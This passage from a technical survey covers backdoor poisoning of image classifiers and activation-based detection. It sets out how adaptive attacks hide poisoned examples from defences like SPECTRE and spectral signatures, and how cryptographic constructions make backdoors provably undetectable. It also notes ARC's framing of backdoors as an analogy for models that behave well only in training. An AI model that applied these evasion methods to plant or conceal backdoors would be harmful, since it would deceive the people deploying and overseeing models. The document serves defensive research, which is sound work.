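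If each layer amplifies the trigger a little more, poisoned and clean examples should be further apart in layers closer to the output. This fits with the spectral method working on later layers and failing on pixels, but the method did not work best on the last layer. That may be because the last layers discard features of the source class that no longer affect the label, which would bring the poison closer to the clean examples again. These tests compared how much poison a defence removed at each layer, so they are only indirect evidence of how far apart the examples are.

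### How the groups change during training

Liu and colleagues tracked the groups during training on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 10% of the images in each class, so about half of the target class was poisoned. When the trigger was a fixed patch, the poisoned images formed a distinct group early on and later split into smaller groups, which they attribute to differences in the images' contents. The network seems to have learned the trigger first and the contents afterwards. In the bird example, this would mean that triggered planes and triggered cars share the 8 but differ in where the 4 is.

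Other triggers produced different patterns. Poisoned images with a faint picture blended over them quickly formed a group that stayed compact. Images poisoned by WaNet, an attack that warps images, were mixed with clean images at first and separated only later in training.

Liu and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the images and their activation vectors, which measures how much a vector reveals about the image that produced it. With the patch trigger, it was higher for poisoned images than for clean ones, so the network had kept the images' contents as well as the trigger. This fits the leftover features explanation. With the blended picture as the trigger, it fell almost to zero, which suggests that the vectors recorded little beyond the trigger's presence and fits a pure shortcut. The right explanation may therefore depend on the attack. The groups come from t-SNE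 plots, which show which points are neighbours but can distort the distances between groups.

### Does neural collapse erase the separation?

If training continues after a network has fitted nearly all its training examples, the activation vectors of each class tend to converge on the class average. This is called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, every example labelled "bird" would have the same vector, and no method could use that layer's activations to find the poisoned ones.

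In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) argues that neural collapse draws poisoned examples towards the target class. He poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and plotted the last hidden layer's activations in two dimensions. Triggered images from all nine other classes moved into a compact region near the clean images of the target class. But he didn't measure how far the triggered images were from the clean average, so the two groups may still be separate, especially in directions that the plot leaves out.

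Poison can also disrupt the collapse. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), Gu, Javidi and colleagues measured the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between class averages. On German traffic signs, the ratio was 0.16 for a clean network, 1.35 with 5% of the training set poisoned, and 5.06 with 20%. We would expect this if the target class had collapsed to two points instead of one, because the gap between them would keep the spread within that class from falling to zero.

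Another of their measurements suggests that this is only part of the explanation. They counted how often the nearest class average differed from the class the network chose, and took the mean over all 43 classes. The target class alone can contribute at most 1/43, or 2.3%, to this mean. The mean was 1.7% with 5% poison but 16.8% with 20%, so heavy poisoning must have disturbed many other classes too. On CIFAR-10, they found no significant difference in spread between clean and poisoned networks, which is closer to Granziol's account.

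Poison can move closer to the clean examples and still become easier to find, because collapse also tightens each group. If the distance between two groups halves while their standard deviations shrink to a quarter, the groups end up twice as many standard deviations apart. This could be why the WaNet poison became easier to distinguish late in training, while the clean-label poison in the same study merged with its target class. Neither Granziol nor Gu and colleagues report the ratio of distance to standard deviation for the poisoned and clean examples of a target class, so we can't tell from their results whether longer training helps the defender or the attacker.

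## How do attackers make poisoned examples blend in?

If poisoned examples stand apart because the trigger alone determines the label, an attacker can try to hide them by weakening the link between trigger and label. Qi and colleagues built two attacks on this idea. Both are adaptive, meaning that their designers knew the defences they were trying to evade. In both, the attacker controls the data but not the training.

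### Making the trigger an unreliable clue

In an ordinary attack, every training example with the trigger has the target label, so the network can rely on the trigger and ignore the rest of the picture. Qi and colleagues add triggered examples that keep their correct labels. If the target label is "bird", some triggered planes are labelled "bird" and others "plane", at random, and the same goes for every other class. A network that labelled everything with the trigger "bird" would get many training examples wrong. To fit them all, it has to weigh the trigger against the rest of the picture. This should keep the trigger's signal from growing very strong and tie the backdoor to the features the network uses for ordinary classification.

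TaCT's cover images also keep their correct labels, but they make the trigger work only on images from one source class. When cover images get random labels instead, the backdoor works on images from any class.

A trigger works less often when the network relies on it less. To compensate, the attacker puts weaker triggers in the training data than the one used later. The full trigger then gives stronger evidence for the target class than any correctly labelled example gave against it. The training triggers also vary from image to image, so the poisoned examples have less in common and should scatter instead of forming a cluster.

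In the imaginary network with one neuron each for planes, cars and birds, an ordinary backdoor added 8 to the bird neuron, which put a triggered plane at (4, 0, 8), about 5.7 units from the real birds at (0, 0, 4). Suppose the attacker instead poisons the training set with a weak trigger that adds only 4. The triggered planes in the training set then lie near (4, 0, 4), only 4 units from the real birds. "Plane" and "bird" are tied there, so small details of each picture can decide the label. The attacker later uses the full trigger. If it is twice as strong and the network responds in proportion, it adds 8 and puts triggered planes back at (4, 0, 8), where "bird" scores well above "plane".

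### Four defences against 150 poisoned images

Qi and colleagues made two versions of the attack, one that lays a faint picture over the whole image (Adaptive-Blend) and one that adds small patches (Adaptive-Patch), and compared both with six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 poisoned images with the target label, which is 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class. The table shows the share of these images that each defence removed, averaged over three runs.

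| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Dynamic | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| TaCT | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
| ISSBA | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Clean-label | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Blend | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

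SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison in every ordinary attack, but only 6.9% and 0% in the two adaptive attacks. It deletes 225 images from one class in this test. Deleting 225 at random from the target class would have removed about 4% of the poison, so 6.9% is only slightly better than chance. After retraining, the adaptive triggers still worked 69.0% and 94.8% of the time, compared with 76.5% and 97.5% before the defence. The target class's silhouette score was above 0.25 in every ordinary attack, but 0.11 and 0.09 in the adaptive ones.

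These failures occurred even though Qi and colleagues' tests favoured the defences in two ways. They used the true amount of poison to set how many images spectral signatures and SPECTRE removed. They also ran every defence on networks trained with and without random flips and shifts of the images, and reported the better result.

Activation clustering removed none of the poison from two ordinary, non-adaptive attacks, Blend and ISSBA. Where it also removed none from adaptive attacks, that is therefore weak evidence that their hiding worked. Three of its other averages over three runs are close to a third, which suggests that it found nearly all the poison in one run and none in the other two. The failures are probably due to the small amount of poison. By the same rough calculation as for SCAn, poison that makes up 3% of a class must lie about 4.8 standard deviations from the clean data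 before separating the two is a better split than dividing the clean data in half. With 300 poisoned images, the required distance falls to about 3.5, and activation clustering found 85% of the Blend poison but still none of the ISSBA poison.

The adaptive attacks add correctly labelled triggered images to the 150 mislabelled ones, so they alter more of the data than the ordinary attacks do, which could make the comparison unfair. But in the test where the ordinary attacks also altered 300 images, SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of the poison in all six attacks.

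Adaptive-Blend needed both its weak, varied triggers and its correctly labelled examples. Without the correctly labelled examples, SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison. With those examples but an unchanging full-strength trigger, SPECTRE removed 28%, and the attack worked only 52% of the time even before any poison was removed. Using less poison did not hide it, since SPECTRE still caught 84% when an ordinary Blend attack used 50 images.

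Other tests gave less clear results. On CIFAR-10 with a different network, VGG-16, spectral signatures found more than half of the poison from both adaptive attacks. On German traffic signs, the method found 43% and 74% of the poison but also discarded 18% and 25% of the clean images. SPECTRE found no poison from either adaptive attack on the traffic signs, but it also found none from three of the four ordinary attacks, so we can't attribute its failure on the adaptive attacks to their attempts to blend in.

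### What the hiding costs

The first drawback of blending in is that the attack succeeds less often. Adaptive-Blend worked on 76.5% of triggered test images, compared with 89.0% for ordinary Blend. As Qi and colleagues added more correctly labelled triggered examples, SPECTRE soon found no poisoned examples, but the attack's success rate fell to 57%.

The attacker also has to use about the right amount of poison. Adaptive-Blend worked only 18% of the time with 50 mislabelled images, but with 1,000 the defences began to detect the poison again. Qi and colleagues explain that a pattern repeated so often stands out statistically, and the network learns a strong signal for it regardless of the other examples.

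Some difference between poisoned and clean examples also remains. Qi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups' activation vectors, using labels that showed which images were poisoned. The groups were much closer than in ordinary attacks but still distinguishable. A defender doesn't have those labels, and separating the groups without them is far harder. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data can remove the difference completely.

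Some other kinds of defence can still work against poisoned examples that blend in at one layer. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the network give images of any class the same label, then trains the network to ignore that pattern. It cut the success rate of the Adaptive-Patch attack from 97.5% to 2.2%, but barely affected the Adaptive-Blend attack. A method that retrains the network, guided by a fine-tuned copy, cut Adaptive-Blend's success rate to 9.5%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 81%.

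### An unstable attack

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, put the adaptive attacks through a broader test. They measured ten attacks on four image datasets, mainly with one type of network and partly with two others. They confirm that the attacks leave small traces in the activations. On CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the training set poisoned, Adaptive-Patch had a silhouette score of 0.05, compared with 0.28 for Blend and 0.36 for BadNets. (They compute the score on a two-dimensional map of the activation vectors, so it isn't comparable with the scores above.)

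Getting the backdoor to work is difficult. The next table shows attack success rates. Poison rates are shares of the whole training set. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Attack | Poison rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.3% | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 5% | 30.1% | 66.7% | 41.6% | 20.2% |
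| Adaptive-Blend | 0.3% | 87.9% | 82.0% | 81.6% | 54.4% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 5% | 53.9% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 94.9% |

Adaptive-Patch works well in only one of its eight tests. On CIFAR-10, adding more poison made both adaptive attacks less successful. Perhaps the larger number of correctly labelled triggered images taught the network more firmly that the trigger doesn't determine the label, but Tajalli and colleagues don't test this.

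Attack success varies more between datasets and poison rates than between training runs. Tajalli and colleagues retrained the successful Adaptive-Patch network 14 times with new random seeds and target classes. Of the 15 networks, including the original, 13 had attack success rates of at least 80%, and the lowest rate was 71.5%. Qi and colleagues also got Adaptive-Patch to work 86% of the time on Imagenette, but only after strengthening the triggers and adding more poisoned examples. An attacker may therefore have to tune the attack to each dataset, which is harder for someone who can't train on the victim's data first.

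### When low separation means nothing

A failed backdoor will usually look well hidden. If a network never learned the trigger, it processes an image of a plane with the trigger added as a plane with a small blemish, so the activation vector hardly changes and a defender would find nothing unusual.

BppAttack uses a slight reduction in the number of colours as its trigger. On Tiny ImageNet with 5% poison, the attack worked 98% of the time, and Tajalli and colleagues measured a shift of 1.36 between the activation vectors of clean and triggered test images. With 0.3% poison, the attack worked 5% of the time and the shift was 0.05. The attack mostly failed at this lower rate, but someone who saw only the shift might think it was exceptionally stealthy.

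*TraceGuard* (2026) reports a related pattern for models that handle both images and text. The poisoned data moved farther from the clean data as the attack became more effective, with the number of poisoned examples and the attack's design held fixed.

Failed backdoors don't explain the whole effect. When Tajalli and colleagues left out every network with an attack success rate below 60%, Adaptive-Patch still left the smallest trace in the activations of any attack. But only two of its eight networks reached 60%, and only one reached 80%, so the ranking rests on few working backdoors. The retraining runs on CIFAR-10 are better evidence. Their silhouette scores never rose above 0.20, while the lowest score among 28 networks with ordinary backdoors was 0.37. This comparison still somewhat overstates the adaptive attack's advantage, because the ordinary backdoors used 5% poison instead of 0.3%,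 and more poison tends to raise the score on CIFAR-10.

The measurements also suggest that the attacks hide poisoned training images much better than triggered test images. The silhouette score uses the poisoned training images, while the shift uses test images with the full trigger. On CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 0.3%, Adaptive-Blend had about half the silhouette score of ordinary Blend, but the shifts were nearly the same, at 2.10 and 2.08. We would expect this if the attacker trains with weak triggers and attacks with a strong one.

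### Hidden in one place, visible in another

An attacker may also leave traces outside the activations. The trigger changes the image, and the backdoor changes the network's weights, sometimes by making a few channels unusually sensitive. Tajalli and colleagues ranked the attacks by their traces in the activations, the images and the weights. In the selected results below, 0 is the smallest trace among the tested networks and 1 is the largest.

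| Attack | Image | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

BppAttack and WaNet are nearly invisible to a person but leave obvious traces inside the network. Narcissus, a clean-label attack with a computer-optimised trigger, is easier to see but leaves fainter traces inside the network. No single attack left a smaller trace than the others in all three places.

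The evidence doesn't show that attackers who hide a backdoor in one place must make it more visible in another, though the paper's title hints at such a trade-off. The rank correlation between traces in the image and traces in the activations was −0.11, and between the image and the weights it was −0.24. With so few attacks, both are compatible with no relationship. Traces in the activations and in the weights even tended to be small together, with a correlation of 0.35. Still, a small trace in one place doesn't guarantee a small trace elsewhere.

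The ranking of attacks by the traces they leave in the activations also depends on the network. It was similar for two convolutional networks, the traditional type for images, but changed a good deal for a vision transformer, a newer type, where several of the backdoors no longer worked.

### Attackers who control training

An attacker who runs the training can directly train the classifier to produce similar activations for triggered and clean inputs. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, did this by training two networks against each other. They trained one to identify which activation vectors came from triggered images, and the other, the classifier, to give the labels the attacker wanted while making the first network fail. If this succeeds, the triggered and clean vectors have almost the same distribution, and a defender who examines the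 layer they come from will find little to distinguish them.

On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 1.5%, and activation clustering reduced it to 1.9%. When Tan and Shokri trained the network to hide the backdoor, the attack still succeeded 97.3% of the time after spectral signatures and 96.2% of the time after activation clustering.

This kind of hiding is a property of the trained network, though, so it should disappear if a defender trains a new network on the poisoned data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested a defence of this sort against an attack that makes poisoned features resemble clean ones. Attack success fell from 80.8% to 1.9%, and the paper also attributes this to the difficulty of transferring the hiding to a model trained without the attacker's objective. The defence also steers poisoned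 and clean features into separate branches of the network, so ordinary retraining might not work as well.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) introduces Grond, the attack that leaves the smallest traces in the weights. During training, the attacker adjusts the weights so that the backdoor doesn't depend on a few sensitive parts of the network. The paper reports that Grond resists five methods for detecting backdoored models and two for detecting triggered inputs.

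### Later defences

Several newer defences use other layers as well as the last hidden layer. A triggered plane may end up among the birds in the last hidden layer, but it probably didn't start among them. At every layer, *TED-LaST* ranks an input's neighbours by distance and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. For a real bird, another bird usually ranks near the top at every layer. For a triggered plane classified as a bird, the nearest bird may rank far down the list in early layers and rise later. The method then compares the input's sequence of ranks with those of clean examples from the predicted class, giving more weight to layers that separate that class well.

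On CIFAR-10, *TED-LaST* reached F1 scores of 93.7% against Adaptive-Blend and 92.9% against Adaptive-Patch, while SCAn detected nothing. On German traffic signs, the scores were 96.7% and 98.0%. The method needs clean examples, and these tests used 200 per class. Half of the tested inputs were poisoned, which makes the F1 scores higher than they would be if poisoned inputs were rarer. The CIFAR-10 results on Adaptive-Patch imply that the method catches 91% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. At those rates, if only 1% of inputs carried a trigger, about 16% of its alarms would be correct.

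Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) describe a method in *FLARE* that needs no clean examples. They found that the layer where poisoned data separates from clean data varies by attack, so the method collects unusually high or low activations from all hidden layers. It then divides the whole training set into two clusters and treats the more stable one as poisoned, because examples that share a trigger should form a compact group. They report that the method works against 22 attacks and remains effective against adaptive ones.

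Other defences examine the whole model instead of single examples. *BAN* (2024) adds noise to the neurons to test the model's parameters. It detected all the backdoored networks in tests of two attacks that reduce the difference between activations. The older Neural Cleanse scored 90% on one of these attacks, by Qi and colleagues. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* reports 98% detection of Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10.

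Some defences may not need to find all the poisoned examples. In a test with weakened and varied triggers, *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) missed many poisoned examples, mostly ones with a faint trigger, but caught most of those with a strong trigger. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), a method for training a clean model on poisoned data, withstood TaCT and both adaptive attacks on four datasets. Two of the seven rival defences, one of them based on SCAn, also stopped the attacks but clearly reduced accuracy.

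It is unclear how much these successes should reassure a defender, because Qi and colleagues designed their attacks against methods that look for separate groups in a single layer. Those attacks are not strictly adaptive against a defence that works differently, so a fair test needs an attacker who knows the new method. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 58% consider an adaptive attacker of some kind.

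Some newer papers try to break their own methods. *RPP* (2026) tested its detector against weaker triggers and against a mixture of mislabelled and correctly labelled triggered images. The detector still caught a substantial share of the weakly triggered images, though fewer when the classes were very unequal in size. *TED-LaST* went further and tested its detector against combinations of Qi and colleagues' tricks with a trigger whose target class depends on the source class and the trigger's strength. The detector's F1 score stayed above 85% for every combination.

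## Is there any guarantee that poison can be detected?

Testing a detector against known attacks can't rule out an attack nobody has thought of yet. A proof could rule out such attacks, but only those that satisfy its assumptions. The proof by Wang and colleagues for filters like SPECTRE, for example, assumes that clean and poisoned activation vectors each follow a Gaussian distribution. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that every defence needs some assumption, because the data alone can't show whether a feature is a trigger.

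### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on the modified dataset tended to classify other images as cats when the researchers added a hat to them. The hat works as a trigger, but a cat in a hat is also a plausible photograph with a correct label. If ImageNet had happened to include many such photographs, the training set could have looked the same without any attack. A detector that has only the training set must give the same answer in both cases, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm.

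Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to alter the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the photograph "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 weaknesses of this kind in 56 models downloaded from the internet. One model gave 94% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images the wrong label the researchers had chosen when a patch covered 0.9% of each image. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed 90% of the verdicts.

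The paper attributes activation clustering's poor silhouette scores on these triggers to the features they exploit, which the network learned from normal data. Triggered inputs therefore have ordinary-looking activations. Cleaning the training set wouldn't help, since it contains no poison. Retraining a model on images with artificially generated patches cut the success rate of such patches from 95% to 27%, but also lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

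### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average output on images with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training images have that feature. The output here is the margin by which the network favours the image's given label. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

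$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Adding one more photograph of a rare dog breed helps the network recognise that breed, but adding one more photograph with grass in it changes little. A successful trigger must raise the output from low to high within a limited number of poisoned examples, so its strength, meaning the effect of adding one more example, must be large at some point. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's first.

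"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" estimates the strength of features by training 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 and fitting a linear formula that predicts the output for each image from which training images were used. The paper proves that if the formula is accurate enough, and the trigger is stronger than every other equally common feature by a wide enough margin, the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. Solving that problem exactly takes too long and requires knowing the number of poisoned examples, so the paper uses an approximate search, which the proof doesn't cover.

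The search worked well in practice. In one dirty-label attack with 1.5% of the training set poisoned, the network classified 20% of triggered images correctly. That figure was still 20% after activation clustering or SPECTRE, but rose to 31% after spectral signatures and 85% after the new method. The new method brought it to between 83% and 85% in each of eight attacks. SPECTRE's failure is surprising, given how much poison it removed in other tests, and Khaddaj and colleagues don't explain it.

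The researchers' own assumption initially failed in one of the eight attacks. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the training set, and even a random half of the set contained so much poison that one more poisoned image made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets fixed this, but the researchers diagnosed the problem by using their knowledge of which images were poisoned, which a real defender wouldn't have.

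### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A company that trains a network for a customer can hide a backdoor in it without poisoning the data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove two results about this case, which differ in how much of the network the customer can inspect.

If the customer can only submit inputs and read the outputs, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier with digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. In a loan application, for example, the signature could be in the least significant digits of the amount requested. When the signature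 is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's decision.

Without the secret key, the customer can't feasibly find any input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on the same assumption. But a customer who can read the weights might notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide.

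The other result holds even if the customer has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple families of networks. One is random Fourier feature networks, which classify an input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

The training program draws the vectors $g_i$ and the numbers $b_i$ at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the weights $w_i$. The attacker runs this program on the correct data without changing it, but rigs the random numbers so that adding a secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This flips the sign of every cosine and therefore the classification. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes an implementation. The other family consists of networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs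 and leave positive ones unchanged.

Telling the rigged vectors from ordinary ones would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points) that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient algorithm. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spectral signatures and SPECTRE must therefore fail against these backdoors. In the Fourier case, the rigged vectors bunch into thin parallel layers along the secret direction, but their variance in that direction is almost the same as that of ordinary vectors. Activation clustering is at a further disadvantage because the training set contains no poisoned examples for it to find.

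### Extensions to deeper networks

These networks are much simpler than the ones people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof needs a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, whereas a pre-trained network's weights are fixed and follow no known distribution. The paper tries to extend the approach to pre-trained classifiers with many layers. Other researchers have extended the result to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent versions it came from. This is still far too inefficient for practical use.

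Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove the stronger result that, for some deep networks, even a defender with unlimited computing power and all the weights can do only slightly better than guessing whether the network has a backdoor. The result requires a first layer that is random, stays fixed during training, and greatly compresses its input. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

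Unlike an ordinary backdoor, this one relies on a secret vector that changes an input substantially when added to it but leaves the network's output almost unchanged. This could let an attacker disguise a harmful input as a harmless one. Since the later layers preserve distances, the original and altered inputs must already have similar activation vectors after the first layer. A method that compares activation vectors would therefore find almost no difference between them.

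Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the 2022 construction for random Fourier features. An outsider who doesn't know the secret vector can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as powerful as those the vector provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, even though it is undetectable. In the new construction, the owner's advantage grows exponentially with the amount of compression in the first layer.

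### A game with a random trigger

Even if nobody can tell whether a model has a backdoor, it may be possible to recognise a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for AI systems that behave well only in training. The game has four steps:

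1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which.

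The trigger has to be random. Otherwise the attacker could choose any two similar functions and an input on which they differ, and nothing would distinguish the original function from the backdoored one.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the available functions can label in every possible combination. To detect the trigger, the defender trains many new models on small random samples labelled by the suspect function, then runs them on the suspicious input. If most of their outputs differ from the suspect function's, the input is probably the trigger.

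For example, suppose the backdoor changes one answer in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000. Each new model can learn from about 200,000 examples with at most a 20% chance that any of them has a changed answer. By the bound in the proof, the defender fails at most about 1.5% of the time. But according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with ten million parameters, the same backdoor would change far too many answers for the proof to apply, though networks often learn from fewer examples than the VC dimension suggests.

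The general strategy takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples, the defence can also run efficiently. However, under cryptographic assumptions that include indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits of moderate size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The attacker can change a circuit's answer on one input, and an efficient defender given that input can do only negligibly better than guessing.

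### Looking at how the answer comes about

The voting strategy doesn't use the inner workings of the suspect function. Christiano and colleagues also give a defence that does, for decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf with the answer. The defender flags an input if it reaches a very deep leaf.

This works because the original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. There can't be many such inputs, so at least one of the trigger's two leaves must be deep. It is probably the one in the backdoored tree, because random inputs seldom reach deep leaves in the original. If a tree has 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely, fewer than one input in a million reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more.

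This resembles activation methods, which also look for unusual events inside the model, but the idea doesn't extend easily to other functions. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, with a backdoor that changes the answer on exactly one input, the trigger. Looking for a gate (a single "and" or "or" step) that receives an unusual combination of values doesn't catch the trigger, because every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight on random inputs. An equivalent formula contains a part that is almost never true except on the trigger, so a defender may have to rewrite a computation before anything in it looks unusual.

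### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without checking for germs first. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this analogy for a defence that removes backdoors without detecting them. It builds on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and applies the identity

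$$x + y = (x + u) + (y - u)$$

The program performs the two operations in brackets and then adds the results. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same idea works for a machine-learning model if the true labels are close to a linear function of the inputs. To classify a suspicious input, the defender picks two other points on a straight line through it, gets the model's labels for them, and extrapolates from those labels to predict the input's label. The defender chooses the points so that each, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. The model must be accurate on most such inputs, or it would fail a normal accuracy test. The defender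 repeats this many times and takes the median prediction. Even if the attacker chose the suspicious input, they cannot control which points the defender picks.

The defence guarantees less precision than the original model has on most inputs. To guarantee a prediction within a distance $\delta$ of the right value, the basic version needs a model whose error on most inputs is at most $\delta/20n$, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues have similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

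This defence assumes nothing about how the attacker built the model, except that it has a certain accuracy, which the defender can check. But the defender must also know that the true labels follow a simple mathematical pattern. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that researchers have almost no formal description of how image datasets are distributed, so the defence can't yet be used on the photographs that most activation methods were tested on.

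### Why ordinary attacks can still be caught

The attackers in the impossibility proofs rig the random numbers used in training or write the backdoored function themselves, which someone who only poisons data cannot do. A defender who uses activation clustering normally trains the network and so controls the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the success of spectral signatures suggests that data poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor.

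In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a related limit on attackers who rely on the labels of poisoned examples, as in dirty-label attacks. Such an attack works only if ordinary training learns the rule for which inputs count as triggered. A defender with the same number of examples, each correctly marked as triggered or not, could run the same training and learn the rule too. So an attacker can't use poisoning to plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

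Kaneko tested this on four language models with inputs of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, an input was triggered if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggered inputs, the backdoored models distinguished new triggered inputs from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both the backdoored models and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

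The proof doesn't guarantee that a defender can find the poison, because it assumes that someone has already marked the triggered examples. A defender cleaning a training set has all the poisoned examples but doesn't know which ones they are. Activation methods can often identify them when the trigger is a simple patch that always comes with the target label, because their activations then tend to form a separate group, but none of these theorems guarantees that they will.

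## Can a deployed model recognise a triggered input when it arrives?

A deployed model receives inputs one at a time, so the defender has no group of poisoned examples to look for. Instead, the defender records the activation vectors of a reference set of trusted inputs and measures how unusual each new input's vector is compared with them.

Detection is much harder without a group of inputs to compare. SCR, a method by Yang and colleagues, rebuilds each training image's activation vector as a weighted average of trusted vectors from the same class, leaving a remainder that the average can't reproduce. It then looks for a direction that many remainders in a class share, and scores the images along it. When Yang and colleagues scored each image only by the size of its own remainder, the share of poisoned images caught fell from over 99.5% to 70% on CIFAR-10, 16% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on Tiny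 ImageNet. The comparison is a little unfair because scoring by size also raised fewer false alarms, but only that kind of score is available for a single input.

### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance from the average of the reference set is a poor measure because it ignores how much the reference vectors vary in each direction. Suppose each reference vector has two numbers, and the set has an average of (0, 0) and the same covariance matrix as the four points in the spectral signatures example. The variance is then 9 along the diagonal through (3, 3) and 1 along the other diagonal. Two new inputs have activation vectors (3, 3) and (2.5, −2.5). The first is 4.2 units from the average and the second is 3.5, so the first looks more suspicious by ordinary distance.

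The Mahalanobis distance divides the distance in each direction by the standard deviation in that direction:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-c)}$$

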